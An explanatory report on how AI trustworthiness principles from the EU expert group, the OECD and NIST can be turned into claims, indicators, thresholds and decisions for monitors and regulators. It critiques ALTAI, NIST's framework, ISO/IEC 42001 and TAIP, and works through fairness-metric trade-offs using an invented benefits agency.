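# Turning AI trustworthiness principles into evidence for monitoring and regulation

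## What are AI trustworthiness principles, and what would count as evidence for them?

AI trustworthiness principles are broad qualities that an AI system should have, such as fairness, robustness, transparency and accountability. Governments, companies and research institutions have published nearly one hundred sets of such principles and guidelines, according to Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) in *AI and Ethics*. They set out aims for AI in general, but an official who must decide whether a particular system may go into use, or stay in use, needs evidence about that system. Getting from the principles to that evidence takes a good deal of work.

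Discussions of AI trustworthiness usually refer to three lists of principles. The oldest is in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments, and released the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements that a system should meet.

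Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that now has 38 member countries, adopted five principles of its own. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it commit politically to doing their best to follow it. The OECD revised it in 2023 to update the definition of an AI system. A second revision in 2024 added, among other changes, that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

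The third list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, which published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework is voluntary and "use-case agnostic", meaning not specific to any one application (Tabassi, 2023). One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023), sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST is now revising the framework.

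| Source | Its word for the items | The items |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Requirements | Human agency and oversight; robustness and safety; privacy and sound handling of data; transparency; fairness, diversity and non-discrimination; the well-being of society and the environment; accountability |
| OECD | Principles | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability |
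| NIST | Characteristics | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; fairness, with harmful bias kept in check |

In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) found that the other high-level frameworks they looked at either drew on the seven European principles or overlapped heavily with them.

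However, organizations agree more on the terms than on what they mean. NIST, using an international standard's definition, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in a variety of circumstances. The OECD's version also covers foreseeable misuse, and the European group adds a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. A system without a fallback plan could therefore meet NIST's definition but not the European group's.

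### Trust and trustworthiness

All three lists aim at trustworthiness, which is easy to confuse with trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trust is an attitude that people have, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever they trust. People can trust someone who is not trustworthy. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the example of people who were ruined because they trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. O'Neill argued that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", so the first step is to find out who deserves it.

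Zhu and colleagues apply this to AI with a definition from probability. A system's trustworthiness is the probability that it will behave as a person wants it to in future, and that person's trust is their current estimate of this probability. Someone who estimates 99% for a system that behaves as wanted 90% of the time trusts it too much. The estimate can be wrong because people see only some of what the system does, and because they differ in how well they can read technical evidence, in their earlier experiences and in what they expect of a machine. Zhu and colleagues also note that the particular system plays only a minor role in people's trust, compared with factors such as regulation and worries about jobs.

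A survey in which most users say they trust a system is therefore weak evidence that the system is trustworthy. It may be good evidence of something else, for example that the provider explains itself well.

Trustworthiness also depends on the task. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of how several disciplines use the idea, reports that philosophers and psychologists agree that a person may trust someone with one job and not with another. A claim that a system is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the system is for and where people will use it.

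Not everyone accepts that an assessor could establish trustworthiness in this way. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that meeting legal, ethical and technical standards does not make a system trustworthy, because trust grows out of relationships between people and institutions. In one of its examples, an explanation technique satisfies a regulation, but the people affected cannot understand the explanations or have no use for them. This mainly shows a poor choice of evidence, since an assessor could ask those people whether they understood and count the answers. The objection does establish that complying with a standard is different from being trustworthy, and is at best a sign of it.

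Researchers also disagree about what trustworthiness consists of. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, found a "contested terrain" of technical, psychological, ethical and social ideas that sometimes conflict. If that is right, there is no single quantity for a test to measure. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) takes a more modest view, tying trustworthiness to evidence about a system's stated requirements. An assessor could then look for evidence about these narrower requirements rather than about trustworthiness in general, provided that someone has carefully derived them from the principles.

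### From principle to decision

The derivation has six links. A principle names a broad quality. A requirement is a condition that a certain kind of system must meet in a certain setting to satisfy the principle. (The European group uses "requirement" for its seven general headings, which are principles in this sense.) A claim is a falsifiable statement about one system. An indicator is a defined quantity or condition that people take as a sign of whether the claim holds, and it is called a metric when a formula turns it into a number. A threshold is the value of the indicator at which something should happen. A decision is the choice by a person with authority to approve, restrict, change or stop the system.

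Other writers have drawn similar chains. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes how the European group worked from a general standard to four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), then to the seven requirements, and then to a list of questions for self-assessment. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the group's guidelines in its recitals. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) models a flow from regulatory obligation to "operational evidence". The steps in such a chain do not follow deductively from the ones above them, as the following example shows.

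Suppose an agency that pays welfare benefits uses a model to flag some claims for manual review, and wants the model to be fair. Fairness could require that legitimate claimants in one group not face needless reviews more often than those in another. It could also require that every claimant have a usable way to contest a review. The agency can't determine from the word "fairness" alone which requirement to adopt, or whether to adopt both. If it adopts only the first, it could meet that requirement in full and still treat some claimants badly, because, as NIST points out, a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. NIST adds that ideas of fairness differ among cultures and may shift with the application.

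Next the agency has to turn its requirement into a claim that observations could clearly refute, so "the model is fair" is too vague. The agency has to specify the version of the model, the groups, the period, and what counts as a needless review. It also has to specify whether the claim covers the model alone or the configured system, meaning the model together with its data, its settings and the way staff use it. If caseworkers handle flagged cases from one group more harshly, the claim may be true of the model but false of the configured system.

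Self-assessment can easily produce evidence for the wrong claim. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* in July 2020, after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. One of the list's self-assessment questions is whether the organisation has processes to test and monitor for discrimination. A truthful "yes" is evidence that those processes exist, but not of what the tests found. The group states in a disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements.

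The next step is to choose an indicator. For the claim about needless reviews, the agency might compute the share of legitimate claims that the model flags in each group, the share of flagged claims that turn out to be legitimate, or the number of extra days that legitimate claimants wait for a decision. All of these relate to fairness, but they measure different things. McCormack and Bendechache found that quantitative measures are most developed for fairness and that the other principles have few developed criteria. Assessors therefore have too many indicators to choose from for fairness, but may have to invent one for a principle such as societal well-being.

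Zhu and colleagues divide Australia's eight AI ethics principles into two groups. Principles such as fairness, privacy and reliability resemble the qualities that software engineers already specify and test. Transparency, contestability and accountability concern governance. For these, the evidence is often whether something exists, such as a timely process for challenging a decision or a named person who answers for the outcome, and a number would add little. Setting such a condition also involves choices, since someone has to decide how quick a "timely" process must be.

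Suppose the agency decides to measure the share of legitimate claims that the model flags. The two groups will almost never have exactly the same share, so the agency needs a threshold for how large a gap is too large. It also has to decide whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio, and how many months of data to collect before it treats a gap as real rather than chance. NIST rightly says that people should use human judgment in choosing both the metrics and "the precise threshold values", which leaves these decisions to the agency.

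Even after a clear breach of the threshold, the agency still has to decide what to do. It could switch the model off, retrain it, restrict it to certain kinds of claim, or hire more reviewers so that a needless review delays the claimant by a day instead of a month. It could also keep the model unchanged and explain why, perhaps because the older manual procedure was worse. According to NIST, the decision to deploy should rest on a contextual assessment of risks, impacts, costs and benefits. An analysis can reveal a trade-off between two measures, but NIST holds that the analysis can't determine how to resolve the trade-off, because that depends on the values involved.

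Two competent assessors could both start from fairness, measure without error, and still recommend opposite decisions because they made different choices at the second or fourth link. A test result is therefore evidence for a principle only if the links between them hold, and a sceptic may challenge any of those links. An assessor who wants the result to count has to record and justify each choice.

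### What a monitor and a regulator need to know

The sensible choices depend partly on who will use the evidence. A monitor, who might work for the agency or for the company that supplied the model, watches a system that is already running and wants to know whether anything has changed and whether the change matters. This requires a baseline, indicators that staff can compute often and soon enough to act on, and a rule for telling a real change from noise. The European group touches on the need for such a rule in its assessment list, where it asks developers whether they have a mechanism to judge when a system has changed enough to merit a new review of its robustness and safety.

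A regulator has to decide whether an AI system may be used at all, and what proof to require. For that decision, an indicator's level matters more than how it changes over time. The source of the figures also matters, because the provider has an interest in the outcome. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, says that an evaluation should be independent of the developer and able to affect decisions. It also recommends that evaluation continue after release, with evidence from real use, which would make the regulator's work more like monitoring.

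A monitor and a regulator can draw different conclusions from the same indicator. If a model wrongly flags legitimate claims at a high but steady rate, a monitor who looks only for change has nothing to report, although a regulator might have good grounds to forbid the system. If the rate is low but doubles in a month, the monitor should investigate at once, even though the regulator may find that the system is still well within the limit. They also depend on each other, because the monitor uses the evidence behind an approval as a baseline, and the regulator may reopen the approval if the monitor finds a change.

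### The benefits agency's figures

The agency, its model and all the figures below are invented. The agency receives 10,000 claims a month, 8,000 from people in Group A and 2,000 from people in Group B. Some claims are irregular, meaning the agency should not pay them as submitted, and the rest are legitimate. The model flags some claims of both kinds for manual review.

| Claims in one month (invented figures) | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
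|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Irregular claims | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Irregular claims that the model flags | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| Irregular claims that the model misses | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Legitimate claims | 7,840 | 1,920 | 9,760 |
| Legitimate claims that the model wrongly flags | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| Legitimate claims that the model leaves alone | 7,712 | 1,856 | 9,568 |

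The table contains more than a real agency would know. An agency that reviews only the 384 flagged claims learns which of them are irregular, but it has no direct way to learn about the 48 irregular claims the model missed. To estimate that number, its staff would have to review a sample of the claims the model did not flag.

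## Can broad frameworks answer the questions that monitors and regulators ask?

The benefits agency could use a framework as a starting point for working out its evidence. A framework is an organised set of principles with questions, outcomes or actions attached, usually designed for any kind of AI system. Three well-known ones are the EU's self-assessment list ALTAI, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard under which organisations can be certified.

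Monitors and regulators who turn to a framework for evidence need to know what to measure, how often to measure it, what result is acceptable, and what should happen if the result is worse. All three frameworks help people organise their work on AI, but they mostly leave these decisions to the organisation using them.

### How the three frameworks work

ALTAI is a set of questions grouped under the seven European requirements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a mixed team answer them, including developers, data scientists, lawyers, procurement officers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. The team should first carry out a separate assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. Some questions are about the system itself, such as whether it keeps learning while in use, but many are about what the organisation has done, such as whether it has trained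 the people who oversee the system.

ALTAI also has a web version, which charts a score for each requirement and lists recommendations. According to its instructions, Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, answers to the questions in blue contribute to the recommendations, while text in red is for self-assessment. Only the user can see the results, so a regulator would have to ask for them.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) instead lists 72 subcategories, most of which describe a state of affairs that the organisation should bring about. They fall under four functions:

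- **Govern** (19 subcategories) covers policies, training and who is responsible for what.
- **Map** (18) covers the system's purpose, its setting and its likely effects on people. By the end of it, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build or use the system at all.
- **Measure** (22) covers the choice of metrics, the testing of the system and the tracking of risks over time.
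- **Manage** (13) covers the decision to go ahead, the order in which to deal with risks, and plans for incidents and for switching the system off.

Organisations may adopt some or all of the subcategories and carry out the functions in any order, although NIST expects most to begin with Govern and then Map. A companion "playbook" suggests practical steps, which are also voluntary.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation runs its work on AI. As with other ISO management standards, the organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and must correct its failures to follow the standard. An outside auditor can certify that it does these things. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) describes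 the standard as high-level guidance for complying with the EU's AI Act, and compares it to ISO 27001, an older information security standard that plays a similar role for EU data protection law. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether any particular model is fair or accurate.

### One item from each, tested

One of ALTAI's questions on fairness is whether the organisation ensured "a quantitative analysis or metrics to measure and test the applied definition of fairness". Few other questions in the list come as close to requesting a measurement. NIST's nearest equivalent is subcategory Measure 2.11: "Fairness and bias … are evaluated and results are documented". This refers to the concerns that the organisation identified under Map.

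| What a monitor or regulator needs to know | ALTAI question | NIST Measure 2.11 |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Whatever definition of fairness the organisation chose | Whatever fairness concerns the organisation identified |
| How often | Not stated | Not stated |
| What result is acceptable | Not stated | Not stated |
| What follows from failure | Not stated | Not stated |

The benefits agency could satisfy both items by recording the result of a single calculation, even if it showed a large gap between the two groups.

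Neighbouring items in the frameworks fill some of these gaps. Other ALTAI questions cover whether the organisation considered rival definitions of fairness, whether it consulted the affected communities about the right one, and whether it monitors for bias throughout the system's life. NIST says that organisations should test their systems before deployment and regularly afterwards. Other NIST subcategories cover setting a tolerance for risk (Map 1.5), deciding whether deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1), and assigning responsibility for deactivating a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use (Manage 2.4). Measure 2.6 also sets a pass mark of sorts for safety by requiring that the remaining risk not exceed the organisation's tolerance.

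An agency that worked through all 72 subcategories could therefore finish with a written answer to each of the four questions, but it would have chosen those answers itself. A second agency with the same model could set a tolerance twice as high and follow the framework just as faithfully. Because organisations may choose which subcategories to adopt, a third could adopt Measure 2.11 without setting a tolerance at all.

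ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the choice of measures to the organisation. The main difference is that an auditor checks whether the organisation made that choice and acted on it.

### The case for breadth

Defenders of broad frameworks can reply that this is how they should work. Hospitals, banks, benefits agencies and the companies that sell them models can all use the same vocabulary. That vocabulary also carries over between frameworks. *NIST AI RMF*, an entry in arc42's online guide to software quality, reports that NIST maintains documents mapping its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the OECD principles and the AI Act.

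Some evidence suggests that the vocabulary is not arbitrary. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* compared the seven European requirements with the findings of ten reviews of AI principles and matched every requirement to one of the seven most common principles. However, the reviews are not independent of one another, and most appeared after the European guidelines, so the guidelines' influence may explain some of the agreement.

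Broad frameworks can also be adapted to different uses. A wrong flag on a benefits claim can cost a family weeks of income, while a bad film recommendation wastes an evening, so the same error limit would not suit both. The High-Level Expert Group on AI therefore invites organisations to use the parts of its assessment list that are relevant to their system and to add others.

Probably the best argument for broad frameworks is that they cover harms nobody has yet measured, which a regulator who accepted only numbers would miss. ALTAI includes questions on whether workers will lose skills, whether users will become attached to a system that imitates social contact, and whether the system could damage democracy. NIST expects organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and to consider how to track risks for which no metrics exist.

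Finally, the frameworks are intended to guide organisations rather than grade systems. The High-Level Expert Group on AI hopes that its questions will encourage "thoughtful reflection", and NIST says that its actions "do not constitute a checklist". If so, the lack of thresholds is not a defect.

This defence suits NIST's framework better than ALTAI. The European Commission's web page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* describes the list as an "accessible and dynamic checklist", and the web version produces scores. People will be tempted to read their scores as grades, so it is fair to ask how well the scores work as grades.

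### ALTAI's scores in practice

In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, Bousdekis, Foosherian and colleagues (2025) describe a voice assistant they built for quality control at the appliance maker Whirlpool. Factory staff could ask it which defects were most common, or how many defective orders to expect the next day. A team with both business and technical backgrounds then assessed the assistant with the web version of ALTAI. The assistant scored highest on privacy and data governance. It scored lower on human agency and oversight and on societal and environmental well-being, but ALTAI gave no recommendations for either.

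The team therefore learned where the assistant had done worse but not what to change. Bousdekis and colleagues suggest that some questions did not apply to this kind of system, or had no accurate answer among the options, and that the answers lowered the score anyway. Another possible cause, based on the web tool's instructions, is that the recommendations and the self-assessment draw on different items, so a low score need not lead to a recommendation. A reader who sees only the chart can't tell whether human oversight of the assistant was weak or the questions fitted the assistant badly.

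Having several people assess the same system is a more direct check on a score. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud did this in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, a paper for an August 2026 workshop, with a product recommender on a Norwegian website for second-hand goods. The three researchers, who had different specialities, first tried out the questions about human agency and discussed where their interpretations differed. Each then completed the list independently, and two employees of the company that runs the website completed it together, making four assessments.

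The scores still varied widely. For transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero, the other two researchers' about 3, and the company's about 4. The assessments came closest to agreement on technical robustness and safety, where all four scores were low. Tokas and colleagues attribute the variation partly to differences in expertise and assumptions, and partly to missing information. The company had bought the recommender off the shelf, and even its senior staff could not answer several questions about how it worked.

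The recommendations were mostly generic. One was to provide a "stop button", which makes sense for an autonomous machine but is hard to interpret for an online shop. The company called the list thorough but said the exercise was of very little use for evaluating the product. The researchers found the exercise helpful for raising concerns and structuring discussion between people with different expertise. They conclude that the charts are useful for discussion but are not objective measurements.

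Four assessments of one purchased component can't show how much ALTAI scores vary in general. Scores may vary less when an organisation built the system itself and knows how it works, which is where Tokas and colleagues expect the list to work best. Still, a spread from zero to about 4 on the same requirement is a serious problem for using the scores as evidence. If the transparency score rose from one year to the next, a monitor could not rule out that it rose only because someone else had filled in the form. A regulator who set a minimum score would mostly reward confident assessors.

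### Thirteen frameworks and a proposed replacement

Other frameworks might do better. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* looked for frameworks that could support continuous assurance, which means collecting evidence about a system and checking it against limits all the time instead of at an annual audit. The researchers screened 19,069 records, read 124 papers in full and kept thirteen frameworks, including ALTAI and NIST's but not ISO/IEC 42001.

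Each framework received a score from 0 to 5 in three areas: governance (claims, risks and thresholds), operations (how evidence arrives) and audit (how the evidence leads to a verdict). At level 0, the framework defines no process. At level 1, the evidence consists of documents. At level 2, the framework sets out risks and controls, but people still collect the evidence by hand. At level 3, machines can read some of the evidence. Level 4 requires reusable thresholds, a continuous flow of evidence and automatic checks. Level 5 adds sharing between organisations and audits by autonomous software.

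The scores came from 22 yes-or-no questions, which were marked strictly. For example, a framework got no credit for telling an organisation to keep a risk register unless it also supplied a template or structure for one. To reach level 4 in audit, a framework also had to reach level 4 in the other two areas.

| | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALTAI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
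| Highest score by any of the thirteen | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| TAIP, the paper's own proposal | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the thirteen reached level 4 in all three areas. The only one to reach level 4 in operations was a technical proposal that records evidence continuously on a shared digital ledger, and it scored 0 in both governance and audit. Its weakness is the opposite of ALTAI's, because it would produce data continuously without defining what is acceptable.

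There are good reasons not to treat the table as a ranking. The same team wrote the rubric, applied it and designed the only framework that passed. The paper acknowledges this risk of bias and points to its strict rules, but the team wrote those rules too, so they offer limited protection. The rubric also rewards automation, which neither ALTAI nor NIST's framework set out to provide. In addition, the text and the results table put one of the thirteen, an internal audit procedure called SMACTR, in different groups. The low scores for ALTAI and NIST's framework are still believable, mainly because anyone can check in the documents that both largely list things an organisation should have and supply few of them.

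In the proposal, an organisation begins with a claim about its system, breaks it into objectives and risks, and ties each risk to pass-or-fail tests. It gives every test and risk a weight and a minimum success rate. Software or staff then work up from the tests, calculating a weighted average of the results at each level and comparing it with the minimum.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* illustrates this with an imaginary firm of 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The firm claims that the assistant protects data and resists manipulation. Four tests of data protection average 0.85, above the minimum of 0.80. Three tests of resistance to manipulation average 0.77, which is a failure, and in one of them an automated attacker succeeded in three attempts out of ten. The firm gives data protection a weight of 0.60 and resistance to manipulation a weight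 of 0.40, so the overall score is:

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.818

The firm's board had set the overall minimum at 0.80, so the verdict is "Green with Exceptions". The firm has to fix the weakness, but the claim as a whole passes.

If the board had instead given resistance to manipulation a weight of 0.65, the same test results would have scored 0.798, below the minimum. The verdict therefore depended on how much the board cared about each risk. That may be acceptable for internal monitoring, where the board is entitled to set its own priorities and the failed test stays visible. It is much less acceptable for a regulator, who would be relying on a pass mark set by the organisation under assessment, and more automation would not solve this problem.

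### What tools and practitioners add

An organisation might use ready-made tools to fill the gaps in a broad framework. The OECD keeps a catalogue of such tools, which Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*. As of 17 July 2025, the catalogue held 938 tools, including software, checklists and training courses. Twenty-four were trust or quality marks, which are labels or certificates for AI that meets certain criteria. The researchers used the OECD's own labels to count how many tools served each principle, stage of development and type of user. They did not test whether the tools work.

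Transparency was the tools' most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. An organisation that starts with a broad list of principles may therefore have evidence on only the few that have easy-to-find tools. The counts are a rough guide, since one good security test could be more useful than many transparency templates.

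The trust marks were mostly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and rarely for policymakers or regulators. They also focused more on testing and operation than on design and data collection. Papademas and colleagues consider this a weakness because design flaws are expensive to fix later. It is less of a problem for monitors, because they need evidence about testing and operation. The scarcity of marks for regulators matters more here, because a label that helps a company reassure its customers may omit details that an official needs.

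McCormack and colleagues held one-hour structured interviews with fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they found through their own networks. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity and three in data analytics. The others worked in fields such as marketing, product design and customer support, and none was a machine-learning engineer.

Eleven of the fifteen practitioners raised the lack of AI-specific standards for trustworthiness, and eight raised the lack of tools for assessing systems. Eleven said that compliance relies too much on good faith. Three thought that ISO standards were no longer enough and that AI systems need technical assessment in real time. Almost half said that compliance should be a matter of degree, with different metrics and levels for each use. These practitioners wanted somebody to specify the metrics for their own case rather than set one limit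 for everything, so their answers only partly support the defenders of broad frameworks.

The interview participants also raised doubts about certificates. They described audits that focused more on whether documents existed than on how good they were. Some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, and staff bonuses could depend on obtaining the certificate. Two of the fifteen participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve.

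The counts are weak evidence of how common these problems are, because the sample was small and because of how it was recruited. The remarks about auditors concerned certificates such as ISO 27001, not ISO/IEC 42001, so the interviews are not evidence that anyone has abused the newer standard. But under both standards a company pays an auditor to certify its management system, so a regulator has reason to ask how the auditor of an AI management system reached a conclusion.

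### What each user can take from a broad framework

For the person who monitors the benefits agency's model, a broad framework is most useful at the start, as a reminder to look beyond error rates. For example, caseworkers may have begun to accept every flag without checking, or claimants may not know how to appeal. If the agency has completed the relevant parts of NIST's framework, the monitor also has a written risk tolerance and the name of someone who can switch the model off. But the framework does not include a rule for telling a real rise in wrongful flags from a chance one, and NIST discussed the difficulties of monitoring deployed systems in a separate 2026 report. Repeating ALTAI every year would not solve this problem, because its scores depend heavily on who gives them.

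A regulator can use the same framework as a list of documents to request. The agency should be able to produce its definition of fairness, its tolerance, the name of the person who approved that tolerance, and a record of what happened when the model exceeded it. An agency that doesn't know who can stop its model is not ready to use it. Good answers are weaker evidence of readiness, because an agency can follow its procedure faithfully and still have set a tolerance that claimants should not have to accept.

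The regulator also cannot use the framework to choose between two agencies that set different tolerances for the same model. Methods that break principles into indicators can make the agencies' results easier to compare. But to refuse approval because wrongful flags are too common, the regulator also needs its own limit for that particular use and figures that someone other than the agency can check.

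## Where do small sets of metrics fall short?

Broad frameworks let each organisation choose its own measures. One remedy is to have every organisation report the same short list of metrics, which would give regulators figures that an outsider could check.

### What metrics do well

ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards body, contains such a list, with 18 metrics for the data behind AI systems and formulas for calculating them. Completeness, for example, is the share of required values that are present. If a pump's log should hold 25 values and three are missing, its completeness is 22/25, or 88%. Anyone who applies the formula to the same log will get the same answer, and software can easily recalculate it every night. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the group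 behind the metrics has also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset against all 18.

ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. The first, from a NASA simulation of jet engines wearing out, scored well on most of the ten metrics ETSI chose for it. Results were more mixed for the second, a 32,561-record extract from the 1994 US census that researchers use to train models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

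| Metric | Result for the census data | What ETSI calculated |
|---|---:|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Share of values that are present |
| Anonymity | 1 person | Size of the smallest group with the same age, race, sex and country |
| Confidentiality | 0% | Share of sensitive records with masking or encryption |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | Share of women with high incomes, divided by the share of men |
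| Coverage | 100% | Share of five expected race categories that appear in the data |

The anonymity result shows a problem that a general questionnaire could easily miss. At least one person in the data has a combination of age, race, sex and country that nobody else shares, so someone who knew those four facts could find that person's record.

Other results mean less than the metrics' names suggest. Coverage would still be 100% if four of the five race categories had only one member each. The metric for representation bias is a ratio that measures a gap in income. Its value is far below 0.8, the level that ETSI treats as a warning sign, but it would be the same if women made up half of the records instead of only a third. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools relies on a similar ratio.

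Results are also hard to compare. ETSI chose metrics to suit each dataset and applied only completeness to both. Published tests of AI models have a similar problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

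These problems are fixable with better reporting. The failures below can occur even when everyone calculates and reports the metric correctly.

### High accuracy from a model that flags nothing

In the benefits agency's invented month, the model correctly flagged 192 irregular claims and left 9,568 legitimate ones alone. It therefore handled 9,760 of the 10,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of 97.6%. A model that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy, because 9,760 of the claims were legitimate, but it would have missed every irregular claim.

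The exact tie comes from the invented figures, but the problem is common when people are looking for something rare. Only 2.4% of the claims are irregular, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the model handles the other 97.6%. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a missed irregular claim and a needless review, though the agency may consider one worse than the other.

Suppose a third model catches 96 of the 240 irregular claims and wrongly flags 40 legitimate ones. Its accuracy is 98.2%, the highest of the three, even though it catches half as many irregular claims as the agency's current model. An agency that cared mostly about sparing legitimate claimants needless reviews might still prefer it. But the agency would need to compare the harm of missing an irregular claim with the harm of a needless review, and the accuracy figures don't measure either.

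Adding a fairness metric could make the reported figures more misleading. A model that flags no one has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so the gap between them is also zero. An agency that reported only accuracy and this gap could improve both figures by switching to such a model.

The problem is visible in two other metrics, precision and the detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are irregular, and the detection rate is the share of irregular claims that the model flags. The agency's model has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 80%, while the model that flags nothing has a detection rate of zero.

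### Fairness measures that conflict

The agency's model has the same precision and detection rate in both groups, so an assessor could reasonably call it fair. However, it wrongly flags 1.6% of legitimate claims in Group A (128 of 7,840) and 3.3% in Group B (64 of 1,920). Legitimate claimants in Group B are therefore about twice as likely to face a needless review, so another assessor could reasonably call the model unfair.

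Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why this happens with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

In the agency's case, the terms have these meanings:

- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of legitimate claims that the model wrongly flags.
- **p**, the base rate, is the share of all claims that are irregular.
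- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the model's precision.
- **TPR**, the true positive rate, is its detection rate. (Chouldechova writes this as 1 minus the rate of missed cases.)

The equation follows from counting claims. A group with N claims has pN irregular ones, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the number of legitimate claims, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

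With the agency's figures, the two groups come out as follows:

- Group A: (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.5 / 0.5) × 0.8 = 1.6%
- Group B: (0.04 / 0.96) × (0.5 / 0.5) × 0.8 = 3.3%

If two groups have different base rates, a model with equal precision and equal detection rates for both must have unequal false positive rates, unless it produces no false positives or detects no true cases.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally precise for both groups. Both were right, and the two findings were bound to occur together because 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended within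 two years, compared with 39% of white defendants. With those base rates, equal precision and equal detection would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability. The first of its three conditions is that a score of, say, 30% means a 30% chance in each group. The second is that people who turn out to have the predicted property have the same average score in each group. The third is that people who turn out not to have it also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the property is equally common in each group, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof applies to scores from any source, so replacing the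 model with human caseworkers would not remove the conflict.

The agency still has several options. To bring Group B's false positive rate down to 1.6%, it could:

- flag fewer claims from Group B, which at the same precision would cut the detection rate there from 80% to 39%; or
- find better information about Group B's claims, so that precision there rises to 67% with no loss of detection.

It could also equalise the rates by wrongly flagging another 133 claimants in Group A, which would help nobody in Group B. Or it could accept the unequal rates and make reviews so quick that a needless one does little harm. The best choice depends partly on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores decide who receives support, in which case a mistakenly high score may be a benefit.

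Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend one fairness condition over another, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A regulator who required equal results on every fairness metric would usually be asking for something impossible.

### Proxies that miss the quality

The calculations above also assume that the agency knows which claims are irregular. In practice, "irregular" would mean that a reviewer judged the claim irregular. If reviewers have examined Group B's claims more closely in the past, that closer examination may explain some of the difference between 2% and 4%. The recorded decision is a proxy, something people measure because they cannot directly measure what they care about.

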